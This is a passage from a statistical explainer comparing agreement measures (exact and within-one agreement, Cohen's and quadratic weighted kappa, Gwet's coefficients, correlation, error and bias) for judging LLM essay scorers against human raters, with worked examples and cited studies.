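On a scale from 0 to 2, a scorer that always answers 1 has 100% within-one agreement. On a ten-point scale, the same strategy gives about 30%. Within-one agreement of 90% therefore means very little on the shorter scale but a good deal on the longer one. Stemler made the same point about scales from 1 to 4, where he thought within-one agreement below 90% would be surprising.

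On short scales, within-one agreement can vary little even when exact agreement varies widely. Rhode Island's 2025 report covers 26 reading and mathematics questions that pairs of people scored on scales with four or five possible scores. Exact agreement ranged from 57% on a reading question to 93% on a mathematics question. Within-one agreement, which also counts adjacent scores, ranged from about 94% to almost 100%. A reader who saw only the within-one figures would hardly notice that the raters found some questions much harder to score consistently than others.

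Human scores are rarely spread evenly, and luck plays a bigger part when they bunch in the middle. If two unrelated scorers both used the six scores in the same proportions as the human scores in the invented set, their expected exact agreement would be the sum of the squared shares:

0.05² + 0.15² + 0.30² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.23

Multiplying each score's share by the next score's share, adding the products, and doubling the sum (because either scorer could be the higher one) gives a 39% chance that the two scores differ by exactly one point. Luck alone would therefore produce 23% exact agreement and 62% agreement within one point, compared with 17% and 44% if both scorers used the six scores equally often.

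ACT's raters bunch their scores more tightly. If two raters scored at random, using each of the six scores as often as Wood and colleagues report for ideas and analysis, they would match exactly on about 29% of the essays and come within one point on about 72%. The actual figures were 68% and over 99%, so the raters' agreement was plainly not luck. But a raw percentage does not show how much agreement luck alone would produce, which is especially high for the within-one measure. Kappa coefficients are meant to correct for this.

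Within-one agreement also depends on where the human score falls on the scale. Three model scores (2, 3 and 4) count as within one point of a human score of 3, but only two count for a human score of 1 or 6. Stemler notes that within-one agreement is almost always lower at the ends of the scale than in the middle. The compressed scorer is an extreme case, with 90% within-one agreement overall. It is off by two points on all five essays that deserve a 1 and all five that deserve a 6, so its within-one agreement is 0% for the pupils most likely to need extra help or a harder challenge.

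### What speaks for each measure

Exact agreement is easy to interpret. If it is 60%, the LLM gave six essays in ten the same score as the human, and a pupil can apply that figure directly to their own result. A school can also use it without deciding whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 5 to 6, or how large a gap between scores is tolerable.

Exact agreement is simple, but it counts all misses the same, whatever their size. The erratic scorer is two points off on 24 essays. It would have the same 76% exact agreement if it were one point off on those essays, or if it gave a 6 to the weak ones and a 1 to the strong ones, though a teacher would view the three sets of scores very differently.

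Exact agreement can also be too strict when essays are borderline or when scorers consistently apply different standards. Stemler points out that two judges can have low exact agreement and still be highly consistent with each other. The harsh scorer has the worst exact agreement of the four models but is by far the easiest to correct. Adding one point to every score would raise its exact agreement from 5% to 95%, and only the five essays that deserve a 1 would then be scored wrong.

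Within-range agreement allows for legitimate disagreement, such as when two experienced teachers differ over whether a story is "complete" or "well-developed". According to *Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?*, researchers and teachers often accept a one-point difference because the pupil still gets a roughly correct idea of the essay's quality. Tate and colleagues consider this tolerance most suitable for low-stakes work, such as scoring a draft that the pupil will revise. It is harder to defend when a single point decides whether someone passes.

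But you can't tell from within-one agreement whether a scorer has a steady bias or just reasonable differences of opinion. The second human rater and the harsh scorer both have 100% within-one agreement, even though the human's one-point differences cancel out over the class and the harsh scorer's all go in the same direction.

Small differences between model and human scores can also add up. If a test sums scores for four traits, a model could be within one point of the human score on every trait and still be four points off on the total. Within-one-point agreement would be 100% for each trait, but a pupil with a human total of 16 could receive 12. An evaluator should therefore measure agreement on whichever score the school will report or use.

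Within-one agreement also stops being informative once every scorer does well. On ACT's essays, within-one agreement was above 99% on all four traits for every pairing of the two raters and the scoring engine. Exact agreement still differed: for ideas and analysis, the engine matched the raters on 71.1% and 71.6% of essays, and the raters matched each other on 68.0%.

Neither measure shows whether a scorer marks higher or lower than the human. A lenient scorer that gave every essay one point more than the human did, up to a maximum of 6, would have the same 5% exact and 100% within-one agreement as the harsh scorer. With a pass mark of 4, the harsh scorer would fail 30 pupils whom the human passed, and the lenient scorer would pass 30 whom the human failed. For this reason, Kucia and colleagues reported exact agreement together with the average signed difference, the average size of the errors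 and the spread of the scores.

### The 2023 ChatGPT scores

The ChatGPT study by Tate and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has replaced the model several times. It is still a good example of how these two measures are used, partly because the press reported both and partly because the figures need careful reading.

Tate and colleagues took three batches of essays by American secondary school students, which trained raters had scored from 1 to 6 for earlier projects. The first contained arguments about historical questions, the second arguments about literature, and the third a random selection from PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays. The researchers had GPT-3.5 score each essay once, without giving it any scored examples. They chose that model because it was free, so teachers were most likely to use it. For comparison,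 they calculated how often two human raters agreed on the history essays.

| Comparison | Essays | Exact | Within one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and human, history | 493 | 20% | 76% |
| ChatGPT and human, literature | 344 | 19% | 83% |
| ChatGPT and human, PERSUADE | 949 | 42% | 89% |
| Two humans, history | 493 | 49% | 74% |

While the paper was still under review, The Hechinger Report wrote that the largest batch, which had 89% within-one agreement, contained 943 essays. It also reported that ChatGPT's exact agreement was about 40%, compared with about 50% between human raters.

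That comparison of 40% with 50% mixes two sets of essays. The first figure (42% before rounding) comes from the PERSUADE batch, and the second (49%) comes from two people scoring the history batch. On the history essays, ChatGPT's exact agreement was 20%, less than half the human figure.

But the 20% figure probably understates ChatGPT's agreement with human raters. For the history and literature essays, the human reference score was an average of several raters' scores, which can fall on a half point that no whole-number score can match exactly. The PERSUADE essays each had a single recorded score, which may explain part of the jump from about 20% to 42%. Tate and colleagues also used a later version of GPT-3.5 for the PERSUADE essays, so the essays, the reference score and the model all changed at once.

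The human within-one figure is more doubtful. Tate and colleagues say that ChatGPT did better than people on this measure, 89% to 74%, but here too the figures come from different batches. In describing the history essays, the same paper also cites an earlier report in which raters were within one point on 1,019 of 1,104 essays, or 92%.

The 92% figure seems more accurate. The paper also reports weighted agreement, which gives partial credit for near misses, and the human raters scored 96.6% on it, higher than ChatGPT in any batch. A score that high would be unlikely if human raters were two or more points apart on a quarter of the essays. If the 92% is right, human raters scored higher than ChatGPT on both exact and within-one agreement.

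ChatGPT came within one point of the human score on 83% of the literature essays, but by a rough estimate, a scorer that gave every essay a 3 would also have reached about 83%. That estimate is based on the human scores in the batch, which had a mean of 2.69 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.85, and roughly followed a bell curve. The unweighted kappa for the batch, which compares exact agreement with the agreement expected by chance, was 0.01, meaning that ChatGPT matched the human scores exactly about as often as chance would predict.

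Bunched scores also affected the comparison between groups of students. In the PERSUADE batch, ChatGPT matched the human score exactly for 49% of English learners' essays and 41% of the others, and came within one point for 92% and 89%. But weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for English learners, at 0.43 compared with 0.52. The human scores for English learners' essays were less spread out, which makes chance agreement more likely, and only 84 essays were by English learners. A school judging fairness by the raw percentages alone would have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT was more accurate for English learners.

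Tate and colleagues expected ChatGPT to score within one point of human raters at least 90% of the time for students who were not English learners. It reached 77% on the history essays and 89% on the PERSUADE essays. They concluded that it might be useful for early drafts but was not consistent enough for higher-stakes decisions. Tate advised schools to ask vendors for both the exact and the within-one figures, calculated essay by essay, because a model can get a school's average right while scoring many of its students' essays wrong.

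A newer model did not automatically do better. In a letter to The Hechinger Report, Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS described a test of GPT-4o on more than 12,000 essays from the same collection. GPT-4o matched the human score exactly on only 30% of them, and its scores were 0.9 points lower on average. The letter did not report agreement within one point, but that figure could easily have been much higher than 30%, because a steady shortfall of that size would leave nearly all scores within one point of the human ones.

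## Kappa and quadratic weighted kappa

Kappa coefficients adjust raw agreement for the agreement expected by chance. Jacob Cohen introduced Cohen's kappa in 1960 and added a version in 1968 that weights each disagreement by its size. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) uses the squared distance between the two scores as the weight, and it is the most common measure in the studies that Li and colleagues collected.

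### Removing chance agreement

Cohen's kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed proportion of exact agreement, and Pe is the proportion expected by chance. The numerator, Po − Pe, is how far the scorers' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator, 1 − Pe, is the furthest it could exceed chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

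We get Pe by multiplying, for each score on the scale, the share of essays the human gave that score by the share the model gave it, then adding the products. The compressed scorer gave half the essays a 3 and half a 4, and the human gave each of those scores to 30% of the essays. The other four scores add nothing because the model never used them. So Pe is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.30, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.43.

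| Scorer | Observed (Po) | Chance (Pe) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Harsh | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Erratic | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Constant | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Second human rater | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

The constant scorer gets a kappa of 0 whichever score it chooses. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021), a paper on scoring essays through their traits, gives this as a reason for using kappa, since a system that awards every essay the most common score can be right 60% of the time or more and still have a kappa of 0. Kappa is also lower for the compressed scorer than for the second human rater. Both match the first rater on 60 essays, but the compressed scorer uses only the two most common scores, so it would be expected to get more matches by chance.

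The harsh scorer has the lowest Cohen's kappa, below even a scorer that doesn't read the essays. Like exact agreement, Cohen's kappa ignores how far apart two scores are, so scoring consistently one point too low counts as almost total failure.

### Weighting each miss by its squared size

Weighted kappa adds up penalties for disagreement instead of counting matches:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

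Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays with human score i and model score j, Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, and K is the number of scores on the scale. Dividing by (K − 1)² keeps each weight between 0 and 1, but this factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Leaving it out makes the arithmetic easier, and a one-point miss then has a weight of 1, a two-point miss 4 and a five-point miss 25.

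The compressed scorer's actual penalties come from its score table. Its chance penalties are the averages we would get by shuffling its fifty 3s and fifty 4s randomly among the essays. On average, half the essays in each row would get a 3 and half would get a 4. An essay with a human score of 1 would have a penalty of 4 if it got a 3 and 9 if it got a 4, for an average of 6.5.

| Human score | Essays | Actual penalty per essay | Actual total | Chance penalty per essay | Chance total |
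|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 6.5 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 15 | 2.5 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 1 | 15 | 2.5 | 37.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 6.5 | 32.5 |
| Total | 100 | | 70 | | 170 |

QWK is therefore 1 − 70/170 = 0.59. The same steps give the other scorers' figures.

| Scorer | Actual total | Chance total | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 70 | 170 | 0.59 |
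| Harsh | 95 | 360 | 0.74 |
| Erratic | 96 | 290 | 0.67 |
| Constant | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| Second human rater | 40 | 290 | 0.86 |

The harsh scorer has moved from last to first among the four models, partly because the weighting squares the size of each miss. The harsh scorer has 71 fewer exact agreements than the erratic scorer, but its 95 one-point misses add up to a penalty of 95, almost the same as the 96 from the erratic scorer's 24 two-point misses.

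The rest comes from the chance totals. The harsh scorer's marks are low on average, so shuffling them would produce larger disagreements with the human scores than shuffling the erratic scorer's marks, and the same actual penalty looks smaller by comparison. The compressed scorer has the lowest actual penalty of the four models but ranks third, because its scores all lie in the middle of the scale and can't be far from the human scores even when shuffled.

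### Linear weights

Weighted kappa can also use linear weights, which are proportional to the distance between the two scores. A two-point miss then counts twice as much as a one-point miss, instead of four times as much as with quadratic weights.

| Scorer | Unweighted | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Harsh | −0.18 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Erratic | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
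| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second human rater | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

With linear weights, the erratic scorer ranks highest among the models and the harsh scorer ranks above only the constant one. Linear weights count a two-point miss as twice as bad as a one-point miss, while quadratic weights count it as four times as bad, and no rubric specifies which is right. Both schemes also assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which may not be true of essay scores.

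Squaring the distances is still defensible. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, simulated 5,000 scores on a ten-point scale and made the individual errors larger while holding the total distance constant. As the errors grew, the quadratic coefficients fell and the linear ones rose slightly. The quadratic version therefore suits a school that would rather have many small errors than a few serious ones.

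### What QWK mixes together

Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, showed that the score table is unnecessary. QWK is 1 minus the squared error divided by the squared error expected by chance, and both can come directly from the two lists of scores. Written with averages and variances, their result becomes:

QWK = 2 × cov(h, m) / [var(h) + var(m) + (mean of h − mean of m)²]

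The covariance, cov(h, m), measures how much the two sets of scores vary together. It is the average, over all the essays, of the human score's difference from the human average multiplied by the model score's difference from the model average. The denominator is the average chance penalty.

For the harsh scorer, the covariance is 1.325, the variances are 1.45 and 1.2475, and the means are 3.5 and 2.55. QWK is 2 × 1.325 / (1.45 + 1.2475 + 0.95²) = 2.65 / 3.60 = 0.74, as before. For the constant scorer, the covariance is 0 because it gives every essay the same score.

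Pearson correlation, r, divides the same covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, the square roots of the variances. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses this to split QWK into two factors:

QWK = r × 2σₕσₘ / [σₕ² + σₘ² + (mean of h − mean of m)²]

Here σₕ and σₘ are the standard deviations of the human and model scores. The second factor is 1 when the two sets of scores have the same mean and standard deviation. Otherwise it is smaller, because σₕ² + σₘ² − 2σₕσₘ equals (σₕ − σₘ)², which is never negative. QWK is therefore never higher than a positive Pearson correlation. Uto trained a scoring model on essays from the 2012 contest and on ELLIPSE, and its QWK was no higher than its correlation in any of the 14 comparisons.

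| Scorer | Correlation | Factor for spread and bias | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Harsh | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Erratic | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

QWK thus combines how well the model orders the essays, how widely it spreads its scores and how far its average is from the human average. The harsh and erratic scorers have similar QWKs for opposite reasons. The harsh scorer orders the essays almost perfectly, and adding a point to each of its scores would raise its QWK from 0.74 to 0.98. The erratic scorer already has the right average and spread, so shifting or stretching its scores wouldn't help. A developer who sees only the two QWKs can't tell which model is worth repairing, and may even raise QWK by stretching a model's scores in a way that increases its average error.

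### The kappa paradox

Suppose a model and a human each pass or fail 100 essays in two classes.

| | Both pass | Only human passes | Only model passes | Both fail | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Class B | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 |

In class A, each scorer passes half the essays, so chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. In class B, each passes 90%, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. Quadratic weighting doesn't change either kappa, because with only two possible scores all misses are the same size.

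Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. When most essays get the same score, kappa can be low even though agreement is high. In *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023) use the same proportions, with twice as many cases, to argue against relying on QWK alone.

But in class B, a scorer that passed everyone would also have 90% exact agreement. The model finds only 5 of the 10 essays that the human failed, compared with 45 of 50 in class A. The lower kappa is therefore a fair warning for a school that wants to find struggling writers, but it is misleading for a pupil who wants to know how likely they are to get the right result, because the model is right on 90 of 100 essays in both classes.

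Doewes and colleagues also give a more extreme example, in which both raters give nearly all of 1,000 essays a 9. They report 99.8% exact agreement and a QWK of only 0.488, though the scores they print contain four mismatches, which makes the agreement 99.6%. Giving every essay a 9 would also match the first rater on 99.6% of them, so the high agreement is no evidence that the second rater can tell one essay from another. The QWK isn't much better evidence, since it depends almost entirely on five essays.

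Yannakoudakis and Cummins object to kappa's correction for chance agreement. In one of their examples, the human passes 80 essays out of 100. One system agrees with the human on 40 essays and has a kappa of 0.12, while another agrees on 65 and has a kappa of 0. They think the second system should have the higher score. But it passes 75% of the essays that the human passed and 75% of those that the human failed, so its decisions are unrelated to the human's and a kappa of 0 is correct. It would still do less harm in a school than the first system, which fails 60 pupils whom the human passed.

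They argue more broadly that kappa calculates chance agreement as though raters guessed on every essay, in fixed proportions. Real raters guess only when unsure, if at all, so kappa overstates how much agreement is due to luck. That account of how people mark is hard to dispute, but Pe doesn't have to describe marking. It is also the agreement the same scores would produce if someone shuffled them among the essays, and a useful scorer should beat that.

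### Scale, prevalence and position

Doewes and colleagues begin their case with an example of three essays. One rater gives the first two essays 1 and 2, the other gives them 2 and 1, and both give the third the same score. QWK is 0.50 if that score is 3 and 0.79 (printed as 0.78) if it is 4. They describe this as sensitivity to the rating scale, but the covariance form of QWK explains it more exactly. Moving the third essay's score away from the others increases the variance, so the same two disagreements are smaller relative to it.

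They also trained three types of scoring model on six of the essay sets from the 2012 contest, combining the two raters' scores into a reference score in different ways. QWK was highest when the reference was the sum of the two scores. For their best type of model, changing from the mean to the sum raised QWK from 0.793 to 0.855 on set 6. On set 3, it raised QWK from 0.675 to 0.702, just past the usual acceptance threshold of 0.70. A developer could therefore get a model accepted by choosing the sum, without anyone rescoring an essay.

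The higher QWK for summed scores is more likely to come from avoiding rounding than from the longer scale alone. A sum of two scores is twice their mean, and doubling every score multiplies both the actual and the chance penalties by four, which leaves QWK unchanged. But rounding the mean to a whole number gives a 3 and a 4 the same score as two 4s, while summing gives 7 and 8. The higher QWK may then partly reflect a more informative reference score, though it still isn't comparable with a QWK based on rounded means.

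Linearly weighted kappa changed much less on set 6, from 0.655 to 0.656. Unweighted kappa fell from 0.515 to 0.321, because exact matches are harder on a finer scale. Doewes and colleagues found linearly weighted kappa the most balanced of the three, though on set 3 it fell from 0.589 to 0.543. They warn that anyone who adopts linear weights needs a new threshold, since 0.70 was meant for QWK.

Essay sets with the same QWK can also have very different rates of exact agreement. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024) reports the same QWK for sets 1 and 7 of the contest essays, although exact agreement is more than twice as high on set 1.

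Doewes and colleagues tested how prevalence, meaning how common each score is, affects QWK. They started with the score table of a real model on set 4, whose essays are scored from 0 to 3. The model had 66% exact agreement and a QWK of 0.765. They then moved more and more of the essays with matching scores to a score of 1 and left the mismatches unchanged. Exact agreement stayed at 66%, but QWK fell to 0.599, below the 0.70 threshold the model had originally passed.

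Then they changed the position of the matches. In the last of those tables, 1,000 essays matched at one score near the middle of the scale and 5 matched at one end. Swapping the two numbers raised QWK from 0.599 to 0.855, even though the misses stayed the same. With 1,000 essays at one end of the scale, the scores were much more spread out, so the chance penalty rose from 0.105 to 0.290 (on weights from 0 to 1) while the actual penalty stayed at 0.042.

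The defence of QWK is that it corrects for chance agreement and penalises larger misses more heavily, while raw percentages do neither. This answers part of the criticism. A model that separates a large group of very weak essays from the rest has shown more ability to tell essays apart than one that has scored mostly average work, and raw percentages do not reflect this difference.

The defence doesn't justify using one QWK threshold for every set of essays. The second human rater's QWK in the invented set is 1 − 0.40/2.90 = 0.86. In a class of more similar writers, where both raters' scores had half the variance but the gaps between them stayed the same, it would be 1 − 0.40/1.45 = 0.72, even though the raters were just as careful. A school whose pupils write at similar levels will see lower QWKs than a state-wide test. If it uses the test's threshold, it may reject a model that makes no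 more mistakes than one that meets the threshold on the test.

In *Beyond Holistic Scores*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) grouped trait scores for argumentative essays into weak, fair and strong. They compared LLMs on QWK and on weighted F1, which measures how accurately a model assigns the categories but doesn't correct for chance. On sentence fluency, the small open model Ministral-3 8B had an F1 of 0.68 and a QWK of 0.19, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had 0.60 and 0.34. Ministral was better at assigning the right category, but GPT-5.1 did better after accounting for chance and the distance between categories. If most essays were "fair", a model could get a high F1 largely by choosing that category, which chance correction is meant to discount.

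Other researchers add a raw percentage. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports within-one agreement alongside QWK because both the human and the model scores clustered around their averages, which can make chance correction misleading. Clustering also inflates within-one agreement, so the two figures err in opposite directions and are more useful together. Doewes and colleagues likewise recommend using several metrics and examining the score table. They note that kappa handles only two raters at a time, which matters little when comparing a model with one reference score. With a larger panel, an evaluator can average the kappas of all the pairs or use a coefficient designed for several raters, such as Krippendorff's alpha.

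### "Moderate", "substantial" and other labels

Many papers describe kappa values in words, usually with a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch themselves called the divisions arbitrary, and they weren't writing about essays.

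The same labels apply to kappa whichever weights are used. On the same 100 essays, the harsh scorer's agreement is worse than chance without weights, "fair" with linear weights and "substantial" with quadratic ones. The second human rater's agreement goes from "moderate" without weights to "substantial" with linear weights and "almost perfect" with quadratic ones. In the example with three essays, changing a single agreed score from 3 to 4 turned "moderate" into "substantial".

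Researchers also differ in the words they use for kappa values. Xiong and colleagues describe QWKs above 0.70 as generally acceptable and those above 0.80 as strong. The erratic scorer's QWK of 0.67 is below their acceptable range but counts as "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. Readers learn more from the kappa value, the type of weights and the human–human figure on the same essays than from any of these labels.

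### Normalised QWK

QWK depends on the essays and the raters, so an evaluator may want to normalise it by dividing it by a benchmark from the same data. The benchmark can be the human–human QWK or the highest QWK that a perfect model could reach, given the errors in the human scores. The meaning of the normalised QWK depends on which benchmark is used.

Uto estimates that ceiling as the square root of the reference score's reliability. Reliability is the share of the score's variance that comes from real differences between essays. The estimate assumes that the perfect model's scores have the same mean and spread as the reference scores. The table shows Uto's averages for the model he trained, with the two divisions added.

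| | 2012 contest essays | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Model's QWK | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Human–human QWK | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Model ÷ human–human | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Model ÷ ceiling | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Dividing the model's agreement with human scores by the human–human figure makes the model look better on ELLIPSE, while dividing it by the ceiling makes the model look much better on the contest essays. The first comparison inflates the model's result on ELLIPSE because the raters there agreed with each other less, the same distortion that Loukina and colleagues found in their simulation.

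Uto also estimates the QWK that a model with as much error as one human rater would reach against the two raters' combined score. The estimates are 0.805 for the contest essays and 0.577 for ELLIPSE, so on average his model fell short of a human rater on both, even though it matched or beat the human–human QWK. These estimates assume that raters' errors are independent, and the true values may be lower if the raters share a bias.

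### Gwet's coefficients

Several alternatives keep the form of Cohen's kappa but calculate chance agreement differently. The simplest, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, sets it at 1/K, where K is the number of scores on the scale. Both classes in the pass/fail example then get 0.80, but the result depends directly on K.

The statistician Kilem Gwet assumes that raters guess only on essays that are hard to score. His unweighted coefficient, AC1, uses this chance term:

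Pe = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K − 1)

Here πₖ is the average of the two scorers' shares for score k. In class B the shares are 0.90 and 0.10, so Pe is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. AC1 for class A is still 0.80. Gwet's coefficient goes up when one score is much more common than the other, while Cohen's goes down.

AC2 is the weighted version of AC1. Yannakoudakis and Cummins recommend using it with quadratic weights instead of kappa because it was the most robust option in their tests. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, found that QWK could be unstable or misleading depending on the number of essays, the balance of scores and the score range. They also favour variants of AC2, and note that researchers have largely kept using QWK despite repeated criticism.

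The invented set suggests a reason for caution about AC2. The constant scorer, which gives every essay a 4, has a Cohen's kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.21. With quadratic weights, its AC2 is 0.86, the same as the harsh scorer's and almost the same as the erratic scorer's 0.87. A 4 is never more than three points out on this scale, so the weights treat most of the constant scorer's errors as near agreement, and Gwet's chance correction removes too little of that credit. Yannakoudakis and Cummins themselves say that a measure should penalise a system that always gives the most common score. An evaluator who switches to AC2 to avoid the kappa paradox should therefore also calculate it for a constant scorer, because a program may reach 0.86 without reading the essays.

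## Correlation, average error and bias

QWK combines several aspects of agreement that simpler measures report separately. Correlation mostly reflects how well the model orders the essays. Bias is how far the model's average score is from the human average. Mean absolute error is the average difference between the model's score and the human score, in points on the scale, ignoring direction.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

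Written out in full, Pearson correlation is:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

Here h̄ and m̄ are the average human and model scores. Each product in the numerator is positive if the essay's two scores are both above or both below their averages, and negative if one is above and the other below. The denominator keeps r between −1 and 1.

The compressed scorer's average is 3.5, the same as the human's, and each of its scores is half a point from that average, on the same side as the human score. The numerator is therefore 0.5 × (10 × 2.5 + 30 × 1.5 + 60 × 0.5) = 50. The two sums in the denominator are 145 and 25, so r = 50 / √(145 × 25) = 0.83. The constant scorer's correlation is undefined because all its scores equal their average, so the formula divides zero by zero.

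Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, with tied essays sharing their average rank. The correlation is 0.89 for the compressed scorer, 1.00 for the harsh one (0.998 before rounding) and 0.58 for the erratic one. The compressed scorer never puts a weaker essay above a stronger one, so its correlation is below 1 only because it gives so many essays the same score.

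Ties are unavoidable when 100 essays share six scores. Yannakoudakis and Cummins warn that Pearson and Spearman correlations both become less reliable as ties increase, and suggest Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that handles ties better. They also note that a few outlying essays can raise or lower the Pearson correlation, while Spearman is much more robust. They advise reporting a rank correlation alongside a measure of agreement. Low agreement with a high rank correlation suggests that the model orders essays well but uses the scale differently from the human raters.

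### When a shift or a change of spread matters

Adding a point to every model score also raises the model's average by a point, so m − m̄ and r stay the same. Multiplying every model score by the same positive number multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of r by that number, so it cancels. If a model gave each essay 1.75 points plus half its human score, a human score of 1 would become 2.25 and a 6 would become 4.75, but the correlation between the model and human scores would be a perfect 1.

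LLMs whose scores correlate similarly with human scores can still differ widely in how harshly they grade. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLMs score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on its scale from 0 to 1000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average.

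This harshness hardly matters if a university only wants to rank its applicants and the same model scores all of them. The harsh scorer would pick exactly the same top 20 essays as the human. But when there is a pass mark, a harsh model fails pupils whom the human passed. In Sunkavalli's worst case, 56% of results at a cut score were wrong fails, and calibrating the model against human-scored essays reduced this to 10%.

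Even for ranking, a higher correlation doesn't guarantee a better selection, because correlation depends on scores across the whole range of essays, while selection depends on scores near the cutoff. The compressed scorer (correlation 0.83) gives a 4 to all of the top 50 essays. If the university filled 20 places from those 50 by lot, it would pick about 8 of the 20 best. The erratic scorer (0.67) gives a 5 or a 6 to 20 essays, and 14 of those are among the 20 best.

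The ranking also becomes unreliable if the scoring model changes partway through. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity shifted in every pair, by as much as 133 points. Two equally good applicants, one scored before an upgrade and one after, could end up far apart in the ranking.

### Correlation depends on the range of essays

Suppose a model's score is the human score plus a random error that has nothing to do with the essay, with a variance of 0.5. The correlation is then:

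r = √[var(h) / (var(h) + 0.5)]

With the invented set's human variance of 1.45, r is √(1.45/1.95) = 0.86. In a class of more similar writers, with a human variance of 0.5, r is only √(0.5/1.0) = 0.71, even though the errors are the same size. Statisticians call this effect range restriction, and it also lowers QWK.

A correlation of 0.71 also sounds better than it is. In that second class, giving every essay the class average would produce an average squared error of 0.5, the same as the model's. In the simulation by Loukina and colleagues, the worst group of systems had squared errors about as large as those from giving every essay the average, yet its scores correlated at 0.71 with the true scores. Such scores contain some information about which essays are better, but they are too noisy to use as they stand.

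The classic warning against using correlation to measure agreement comes from medicine. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The readings correlated at 0.94 across all 17 people, but at 0.88 among those below 500 litres a minute and 0.90 among the rest. They pointed out that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agreed less well within each group than across all 17 people.

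### Average error and bias

Three other measures use the differences between the scores directly:

Mean absolute error = Σ|m − h| / N

Root mean squared error = √[Σ(m − h)² / N]

Bias = Σ(m − h) / N

The first two ignore the direction of an error, while in the third, errors in opposite directions cancel out. The last column below compares the spread (standard deviation) of each scorer's marks with that of the human reference scores.

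| Scorer | Pearson correlation | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | Bias | Spread ÷ human spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Harsh | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.95 | 0.93 |
| Erratic | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Constant | undefined | 1.00 | 1.30 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Second human rater | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0 | 1.00 |

Mean absolute error is the easiest of these measures to explain to a parent. The compressed scorer, for example, is off by half a point on average. But the average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. The erratic scorer has nearly the same mean error, 0.48, from a mixture of exact matches and two-point misses.

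Root mean squared error (RMSE) separates the two scorers because squaring gives large misses more weight. It is never smaller than the mean absolute error, and a big gap between them means the errors vary widely in size. The harsh scorer's two figures are almost equal, since nearly all its misses are one point, while the erratic scorer's RMSE is twice its mean absolute error.

The square of the RMSE splits into three parts:

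RMSE² = bias² + (σₘ − σₕ)² + 2σₕσₘ(1 − r)

The first part comes from the difference in averages (the bias), the second from the difference in spread, and the third from imperfect correlation. Bias accounts for 0.90 of the harsh scorer's total of 0.95, and the difference in spread accounts for 0.50 of the compressed scorer's 0.70. All of the erratic scorer's 0.96 comes from imperfect correlation.

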